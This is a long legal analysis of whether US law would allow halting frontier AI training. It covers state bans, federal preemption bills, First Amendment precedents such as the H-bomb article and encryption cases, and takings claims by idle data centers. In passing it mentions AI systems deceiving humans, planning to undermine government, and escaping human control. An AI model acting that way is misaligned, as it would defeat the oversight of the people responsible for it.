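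The producers lost the *Pike* argument by five votes to four. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* breaks down the votes. Neil Gorsuch and two others thought judges should not weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan kept the test but thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the claim proceed. Since six justices still accept the test, a developer could use it to challenge an AI law.

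A ban on training inside the state should survive. It would treat California and Texas companies alike, it would regulate only work done within the state, and developers could still sell Californians a model trained elsewhere. A developer's strongest argument would be that the ban brings little local benefit if the same training run takes place in Nevada instead. But a state may decide not to host dangerous work, as Cambridge did.

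A ban on selling models trained elsewhere above the ceiling looks more like the pork law. *Ross* gives the state a good defense, because both laws restrict local sales based on how a product was made. The burden could be larger, though, because a developer can't cheaply make a second, smaller frontier model for one state, and states might adopt different ceilings. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the country's people, so similar bans in those three would cost developers a lot of revenue, but would not forbid the training.

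A state would also have to decide what counts as training within its borders. Engineers in San Francisco can start a training run on chips in Indiana, so a California ban that covered only data centers would not apply to that run. If the ban also covered the people who direct the run, the company could move them to another state. California could not punish training that took place entirely in Texas, with Texas staff, merely because California disapproved of it.

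Developers could avoid a single state's ban more easily than Harvard could avoid Cambridge's. They already rent computing in several states, and they can copy a partly trained model to another site and continue there. A state that hosts a very large data center has the best chance of causing a real delay. If Indiana banned training above the ceiling, Anthropic could not use the New Carlisle site for its largest runs and might need many months to find as many chips elsewhere.

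### Disclosure laws and votes on data centers

No state has banned frontier training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

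Under all three, a company could train a model of any size if it published its framework, passed its audits and reported its accidents. The California legislature went further in 2024 and passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Local voters have gone much further in restricting data centers. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 ballot measures on the subject in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures restricted construction in various ways, and nearly all went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity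 bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes also draw on the police power. Towns usually act through zoning, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). Zoning changes normally exempt existing buildings, so a town that refuses a new data center does not stop a training run in an existing one. Sanders's proposed federal moratorium on construction would not stop it either. If many more towns vote this way, developers will have fewer places to put the chips for the next generation of models, but they can still build wherever local people want the tax revenue.

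### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump wants a single national standard for AI. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An earlier draft criticized California's frontier AI law and a Colorado AI law, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

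Colorado's AI law became the first test. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have helped weaken the law, but they set no precedent.

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. A president's instruction to his own officials is none of these. President George W. Bush told state courts to obey an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners who had not received consular help. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held 6–3 that his memorandum could not displace the state's rules, because neither Congress nor the Constitution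 had given him that power.

Congress has not given Trump the power either. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Yale Journal on Regulation essay, written before Trump signed the order, compares his position to Truman's in the steel case, though it acknowledges that one chamber's vote carries less weight than a statute.

The task force can still ask a judge to strike down a state law under the Constitution. The essay argues that the Justice Department should be able to sue over laws that discriminate against other states, but should not ask judges to balance burdens and benefits under *Pike*, because that choice belongs to Congress. The department would have no discrimination claim against a training ban that applied equally to local companies. It would also struggle to find a conflicting federal statute, because none regulates frontier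 training.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has tried to establish a conflict between federal and state law. In July 2026 it sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. MBHB doubts that courts would read the commission's 1914 founding act as a basis for overriding state rules on new AI tools. The commission would find it even harder to present a flat limit on computing as a matter of deception.

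Only Congress can settle the matter, and in March 2026 the White House asked it for a uniform national standard. The request does not change current law, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would bar, for three years, state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would still allow general laws and rules on how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

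That clause would clearly block a state version of the example halt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could also displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, 2026), in July. Section 9 would bar states from putting new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. The audit provision also covers any certification or "other approval" that a state makes a condition of training. The bill does not mention outright state bans, so, read literally, it would let a state forbid training above 10^26 operations but not offer developers a license to exceed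 the limit.

Developers would reply that such a ban conflicts with the bill as a whole, which lets them train large models if they meet federal requirements. The nearest precedent is *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had suspended new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but let the suspension stand because the state had acted to protect electricity customers from rising costs. If Congress took over frontier safety in the same way, courts might strike down a state ban based on the danger of superintelligence, while a data center ban based on utility bills would have a better chance of surviving.

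The FRONTIER Act would limit federal officials too. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development of a particular model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. Willful violations would carry up to ten years in prison. But no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk in any other way. A president who invoked the Defense Production Act or the export laws to prevent an imminent catastrophe would violate the statute, and the developer could sue. Since each order must name a developer and a model, section 8 could not support the example halt.

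LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page last listed the bill as in committee, and like the Sanders–Casar bill it expires with this Congress. Democrats will control the next House. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in force. A state ban on training would have its best chance of surviving under floor preemption, though Congress would have to say who decides which rules are more protective.

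In 1978, Congress also debated whether federal rules on gene splicing should override local ones. Harvard lobbied for a national standard that would override Cambridge's. A House committee approved one in March, and two weeks later a House subcommittee approved a version that let states regulate only where "necessary" to protect local health, according to *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research*. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts defended stricter local rules. Congress passed neither version, and Cambridge still has its ordinance.

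## Free speech: the hydrogen bomb article and the encryption cases

The Cambridge ordinance limited what biologists could do with genes but left them free to publish what they learned. Legislators who want to stop superintelligence may want to restrict publication too, because a paper on a better training method can help developers anywhere in the world. The First Amendment forbids Congress and the states to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts can use it to strike down even a clear statute that falls well within the commerce power. A law's chances in court depend heavily on whether it restricts training a model, running it, publishing its weights or publishing research.

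### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his sources were unclassified, and the editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy protected very little. The managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

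The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on the case, that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a secret, and would break the law by sharing it with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

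In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked the article on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in building one. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

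The injunction lasted about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports on bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren kept the injunction because officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected bomb information as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator containing his own bomb design and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but another Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article appeared in November.

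No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it does not bind other judges. The case is still the best American precedent for stopping a scientific publication. It also shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves little once others can work out the same information. Several government physicists complained that the lawsuit had made things worse by confirming that Morland's design was largely correct.

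### The tests courts use

Courts look first at why a law restricts speech. If it targets a subject or a viewpoint, they apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

Courts are more lenient when a law regulates conduct that happens to carry a message. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. Under the O'Brien test, known as intermediate scrutiny, a law must fall within the government's constitutional powers and further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law may not burden speech more than is needed to serve that interest, though under later cases the government need not choose the least restrictive measure.

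Some conduct gets no First Amendment review. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court refused to apply even the O'Brien test, since prostitution is not expressive and the closure law did not single out bookstores.

Courts are most hostile to a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would allow such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Judge Warren believed the bomb article met that standard.

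A licensing system can also be a prior restraint if people need a license to speak. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires such a system to have short deadlines and quick review by a judge. The censor must also go to court and prove that the speech should be stopped.

### Software as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export license for the program, the academic paper describing it, and instructions in plain English. In 1996 President Clinton moved this licensing to the Commerce Department, which ran it under the Export Administration Regulations, the same regulations it used against Anthropic in 2026.

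In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, struck down the licensing rules for encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The judges compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to explain ideas to one another. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but the court replied that its practical function does not remove protection for what it expresses. The licensing system also failed the *Freedman* requirements because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications that reached the president had no deadline, and courts could not review a refusal.

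The opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is no longer binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The Commerce Department loosened its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled on the question.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) was a similar dispute in Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing the code but required a license for the electronic version. The federal appeals court held that source code is speech. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

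The third case concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it online, and film studios sued him under a 1998 law against spreading tools that break digital locks. In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech, even if few people can read it. But the judges said a program differs from a recipe because it can act at the click of a mouse, while a recipe has no effect until someone reads it and decides to follow it. The law targeted what DeCSS did, not any idea it expressed, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting it.

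*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper on licensing AI models and classifying AI research, points out that lower courts have since used similar reasoning for files for 3D-printing guns and software that simulates nuclear reactors. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### A ban on training

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, sets out the best case for developers in *AI + 1A* (2026). He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about its news feed as a form of editing. AI developers make similar choices when they select training data, set the model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to say. On this view, a ban on training stops a publisher from putting together its publication.

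Two Supreme Court precedents strengthen the argument. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California law on violent video games, the Court wrote that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. A developer could argue that computing is its equivalent of paper and ink, and that nearly every training run above 10^26 operations produces a model that writes. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright ban would come close to the kind of prior restraint that courts almost never allow.

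The government would answer that the example halt regulates an industrial process. The ceiling applies equally to a chatbot and a model that designs proteins, and a developer can train a model to express any opinions below the ceiling. Chips multiplying numbers in a data center communicate nothing, and if all restrictions on inputs to speech were speech restrictions, pollution limits on paper mills would be speech restrictions too. Barthold himself accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's energy use and cybersecurity.

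The government could also cite *Alexander v. United States* (1993) to answer the claim of prior restraint. In that case, federal prosecutors seized a chain of adult bookstores and theaters after its owner was convicted of racketeering and obscenity. The Supreme Court held that this was not a prior restraint, because the owner could open a new business with other money and sell whatever was legal. Developers would likewise remain free to publish anything they could make below the ceiling.

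The closest recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. President Trump then declined to enforce the ban. The justices acknowledged that they had no clear test for laws that regulate something other than speech but fall mostly on speakers. They assumed the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's worry that China would collect Americans' data had nothing to do with any message. They also deferred to Congress's predictions of harm without requiring proof that it had already happened. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted the law was content-neutral but would have upheld it even under strict scrutiny.

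The Court called its ruling narrow and stressed that a foreign adversary controlled the app, which is not true of American AI laboratories. Still, a court taking the same approach would probably uphold the example halt, because preventing a catastrophe is an important interest and the existing models would remain available. The developers' best argument would be that safety tests and licenses could achieve the same goal with less burden. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny could reject this argument, especially if Congress had explained why tests cannot yet show that a model is safe.

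Congress could lose this advantage if its findings said that superintelligence would persuade voters or spread falsehoods, because the law's purpose would then be to suppress expression and courts would apply strict scrutiny. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this risk by listing the ability to deceive humans and by treating a plan to undermine the government as a sign of superintelligence. A statute based on the risks of hacking, weapons and loss of control would be less likely to face strict scrutiny.

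The rules for granting exceptions could also raise free speech problems. The *Bernstein* judges distinguished the encryption licenses from building permits. A newspaper needs a building permit for a new printing plant, but the permit gives officials few chances to censor the newspaper. A license to train above the ceiling would resemble a building permit if the department judged only whether the developer could contain the model and let inspectors stop the run. If officials also judged the model's answers, a court might treat the requirement as a license to speak. The halt statute outlined earlier would then conflict with *Freedman*, because it makes the developer prove that the run is safe.

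### A ban on running a model

A ban on running models gives challengers a better case, because people already use them to read and write. Barthold argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if the government may not hold back a foreign adversary's pamphlets, it may not hold back a chatbot's answers.

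Judges have not settled whether those answers are speech. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, which followed his conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat the chatbot's words as speech, because she doubted that any human had chosen to express them. The case later settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help without giving the model any rights. That seems the most likely outcome, because a user's letter to a newspaper still has value as speech when a machine drafts it.

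The level of scrutiny would then depend on the reason for the ban. An order forbidding models to discuss a subject such as vaccines would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. An order to shut down one model because it can break into computers would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as the DVD program did. The government could win that case with good evidence, but it would have to explain why filters or limits on access were not enough.

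A ban on running every frontier model would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop a great deal of translation, legal research and ordinary correspondence. A ban on using models inside a laboratory to build their successors would burden speech far less, since the public never sees that work. The example halt restricts neither use.

Barthold discusses superhuman AI only in a footnote, where he calls the danger speculative and argues that giving the government more power would make it worse. A court would normally leave that policy argument to Congress. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also makes the danger less speculative than it was when he wrote in March.

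### A ban on publishing weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. People don't exchange ideas by reading trillions of numbers, and weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Mark and Scher say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect object code, but the judges left that question open because Bernstein had not published any. The judges in the DVD case wrote that even object code can be speech, because experienced programmers can read it. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work. A court might therefore give weights some protection, though less than it gives a scientific paper.

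Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government would have a strong case against publishing a model with a proven ability to help make weapons. Developers have found that users can remove a published model's safeguards with a little more training. The trial judge in the DVD case reasoned that once a program that breaks digital locks is on the internet, one must assume somebody will use it. A publisher could reply that the largest models need expensive servers, so harm would not follow from a single click.

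An outright ban on publishing weights above a certain level of dangerous ability might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a licensing requirement that lacked clear standards and deadlines. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies in parks, that a content-neutral licensing rule does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. A rule that depended on a model's answers to questions about pathogens might not count as content-neutral.

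Under the example halt, a company could still release a model above the ceiling to the public if it had finished the model before the halt began.

### A ban on publishing research

Rules against publishing AI research would face the hardest legal test. Mark and Scher conclude that if Congress extended the born-secret rule to AI, enforcing it against a private researcher would be a classic prior restraint. The government would need hard evidence that the particular paper would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark (2025) introduces this research in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point, but the precedents clearly support the analysis on this question.

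*Progressive* gives the government only limited support. The case involved a weapon whose effects were well known, and Judge Warren relied on a statute that Congress had written about that weapon. A paper on cheaper training methods would mostly help people build harmless products, and its connection to a future superintelligence would be uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists told Warren that another technology, such as recombinant DNA, might one day produce knowledge too dangerous to publish. An AI paper with working instructions for a system already known to escape human control might contain such knowledge.

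*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the terrorism case that also rejected a vagueness challenge, upheld a ban on speech under demanding review without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this would help the government defend limits on releasing models. But the ban covered only help given in coordination with a terrorist group or under its direction. The Court stressed that people could still say what they liked independently, and a scientist who posts a paper online is speaking independently.

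The government has more control over the speech of people who have agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. Congress could offer laboratories government contracts or access to classified threat information on similar terms. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, though a researcher can avoid such an order by not applying.

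The First Amendment's protection for publishing research makes a compute ceiling harder to sustain, because open publication spreads training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Lowering the ceiling in response would raise far fewer First Amendment problems than censoring the papers.

### A duty to report

A halt also depends on information from developers, and a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their models' training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law.

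Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the victory was partial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, so he did not apply strict scrutiny. He also declined to use the most lenient test, which lets the government require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, because the Supreme Court has used it only against misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny, said it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending in late June.

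The reporting duty in the outline statute should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because developers would tell the department how many operations they planned and would not have to publish anything. Requiring them to assess in writing how dangerous a model is would be riskier. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risk that children would see harmful content and explain how they would reduce it, because this forced companies to give opinions. Congress could avoid the problem by having developers report the facts and inspectors judge the danger.

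Bernal also rejected xAI's argument that the law's real purpose was to remove bias from AI models. The company had quoted a legislative analysis, but the quoted passage came from a supporter's testimony and was not in the statute. A court that followed him would give little weight to one advocate's speech about AI propaganda when deciding why Congress enacted a halt.

### Speech claims as a route to an injunction

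Developers would probably add a speech claim to any lawsuit against the ban, even if the claim were weak. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, and lower courts have followed them. A developer whose lost revenue did not count as irreparable harm could therefore use a speech claim to show such harm, if that claim was likely to succeed.

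Users who lost access to a model could also sue. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) requires people who claim a right to listen to show a concrete connection to a particular speaker. A business that depended on Fable before the June order could show one, but someone who wanted to talk to a model that nobody had yet trained probably could not. The example halt would therefore leave most speech claims to the developers.

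## Compensation: the wartime closing of gold mines and idle AI data centers

A developer that loses its free speech claim still owns chips and buildings it may no longer use as planned. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and the largest AI sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. The closest precedent for a federal order closing a whole industry concerns gold mines during the Second World War.

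### The order that closed the gold mines

By 1942 American copper mines were short of machinery and skilled workers. The War Production Board, which rationed industrial materials, had already given gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. On October 8 it issued Order L-208, which told operators of nonessential gold mines to stop new development within seven days and all mining except basic upkeep within 60 days. Willful violations were crimes. The board exempted small mines and hoped the laid-off miners would move to copper mines, but few did. It revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

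The owners kept their land and machines but argued that the government had taken their right to mine gold for more than two and a half years. Six companies won in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government. The government estimated it might owe $30 to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, 7 to 2.

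Justice Harold Burton's majority opinion stressed that the government had never occupied, used or taken possession of a gold mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), by contrast, it had seized a coal mine to avert a strike and had to pay the owner. Burton also found that the board had made a reasoned decision to temporarily stop a wasteful use of scarce equipment and labor. He thought temporary economic restrictions were slight compared with the lives and freedom that many people lose in war without compensation.

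Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, wrote that no other wartime order had expressly forced a lawful and productive industry to shut down at such cost. The mines had no other use, and the government got everything it wanted from them once the miners were out of work. He did not think compensation should depend on whether officials had formally taken possession of the mines.

Much like L-208, the example halt forbids an activity under criminal penalties and leaves the property with its owners. But the majority was judging a temporary wartime restriction, not a permanent peacetime ceiling. It helps the government's case that a data center, unlike a gold mine, usually has another profitable use.

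### When a regulation becomes a taking

If the government seizes or occupies property, it must pay the owner, however good its reasons. If it only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the Supreme Court found no taking.

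A stricter rule applies when a regulation destroys all of a piece of land's value. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state must pay for such a loss unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use. For example, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, the owner of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault would get nothing if ordered to remove it. *Lucas* would be of little help to data center owners, because a 95% loss does not count as total and Scalia wrote that owners of personal property, which includes chips, should expect that new rules may make it worthless.

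An older line of cases favors the government even more. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court held that a valid ban on a harmful use is not a taking, even though Kansas's ban on alcohol had reduced the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), it allowed Los Angeles to close a brickyard, which cut the land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, even in artifacts made before the ban. The dealers got no compensation because they could still own the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. A ban on selling models would leave a developer in a similar position, since it could still use its models in-house.

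The most useful peacetime precedent is a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, built in the 1970s to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter decided that reprocessing could help other countries obtain nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped work on the plant's license. The owners sought $500 million, according to the U.S. Claims Court's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these cases, ruled against them in 1988. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), the court reasoned that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the owners had built the plant knowing that regulators might refuse a license.

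The first ground would strongly support a halt, since Carter was acting to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened. The second applies poorly, because AI developers needed no license to build their data centers. The government could still argue that they had warning. The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's data center bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in 2026 that they would support a slowdown if others joined. A court would probably give those statements little weight, because the executives were supporting a rule that did not yet exist. But owners could not rely much on official encouragement to build, either. Federal employees had encouraged Barnwell's owners, and the court held that encouragement without a promise created no liability.

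### Two idle data centers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana as the largest, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. At the typical price, the Indiana site would have cost about $46 billion and Colossus 2 about $42 billion. Costs vary a lot, and Quartz (2026) reports an estimate of more than $400 billion for about seven gigawatts of planned Stargate capacity, or nearly $60 billion per gigawatt.

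Suppose two companies each own a one-gigawatt site worth $44 billion, and the example halt takes effect. The figures that follow are illustrative.

The first site takes in $12 billion a year from customers who train models, and costs $2 billion a year to run. After the halt, its owner sells the same computing to companies that run existing models. Other owners do the same, so the price falls by a quarter and the site takes in $9 billion. Its yearly profit drops from $10 billion to $7 billion. If the site's value falls in proportion, it is now worth about $31 billion.

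The second company chose a remote place with cheap power and a poor network connection, and it has no customers who pay it to run models. It sells the chips for $12 billion, which is 40% of what they cost, and the building with its power supply for $6 billion.

| | Site that can run existing models | Site that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the halt | $44 billion | $44 billion |
| Value after the halt | $31 billion | $18 billion |
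| Loss | $13 billion (30%) | $26 billion (59%) |

*Lucas* does not apply because neither company has lost everything, and it may not cover personal property anyway. The first company would almost certainly get nothing. The second has an arguable claim because it invested heavily in a lawful business that the halt ended. But Mugler lost at least 75% of his property's value and the brickyard owner lost more than 90%, and neither was compensated.

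Few owners would be in the second position, since most chips that train models can also run them. Demand for running models may even keep prices up, in which case the first company would lose nothing. A ban on running frontier models would be far more expensive, because it would put nearly every site in the second position at once and leave few buyers for the chips.

Suppliers, such as a chipmaker that lost its orders under a halt, would have no claim to compensation. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry used nuclear fuel to the Barnwell reprocessing plant, and the fleet became useless when the plant did not open. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that losing a customer is not a taking.

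### A pause of 32 months

A temporary halt costs owners less than a permanent one, though how much less depends on how quickly their property loses value with age. From August 1981 to April 1984, an agency set up by California and Nevada stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to keep the water clear. About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that they had lost all use of their land for 32 months and that this was a total taking of their property for that period.

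In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that whether a moratorium is a taking depends on the circumstances, though he suggested that one lasting more than a year may deserve special skepticism. Courts must compare the loss with the owner's whole interest, including the years after the moratorium ends. The owners had dropped any claim under the *Penn Central* factors. The trial judge thought such a claim would also fail, partly because buyers in the area waited an average of 25 years before they built.

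Unlike a vacant lot, an AI chip loses value during a delay. If AI chips have a working life of five years, a 32-month pause uses up more than half of it. If the second company kept its chips through the pause, it would lose about $16 billion of its $30 billion in hardware, or 36% of the value of the whole site. An eight-month pause would cost it about $4 billion. The 32 months that the Court tolerated at Lake Tahoe would therefore be a much heavier burden on a data center with no other use than on a vacant lot.

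The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has a similar purpose to the Lake Tahoe pause, since it would last until a new department had written its rules. A firm deadline would make it easier to defend as temporary.

### The data center moratorium bill

Sanders announced his data center bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported at the time that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

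Under the U.S. Senate text, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers "may not commence or proceed" until Congress has passed laws ensuring that federal officials review AI products before release, workers share in the economic gains, and new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. The bill contains no clause on compensation.

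Owners of finished data centers would have weak claims, because they could keep running them, though not upgrade them. Owners of bare land would be in much the same position as the lot owners at Lake Tahoe, and their claims would be weaker still where a town had already refused to allow a data center, as many did in November.

A company with a half-built data center would have the strongest claim to compensation. The unfinished building would earn nothing, and the company would have few ways to use or sell the chips it had ordered. The bill would forbid installing them in another new AI data center in the United States or exporting them for use in AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. A court might consider this much harsher than having to wait for a building permit.

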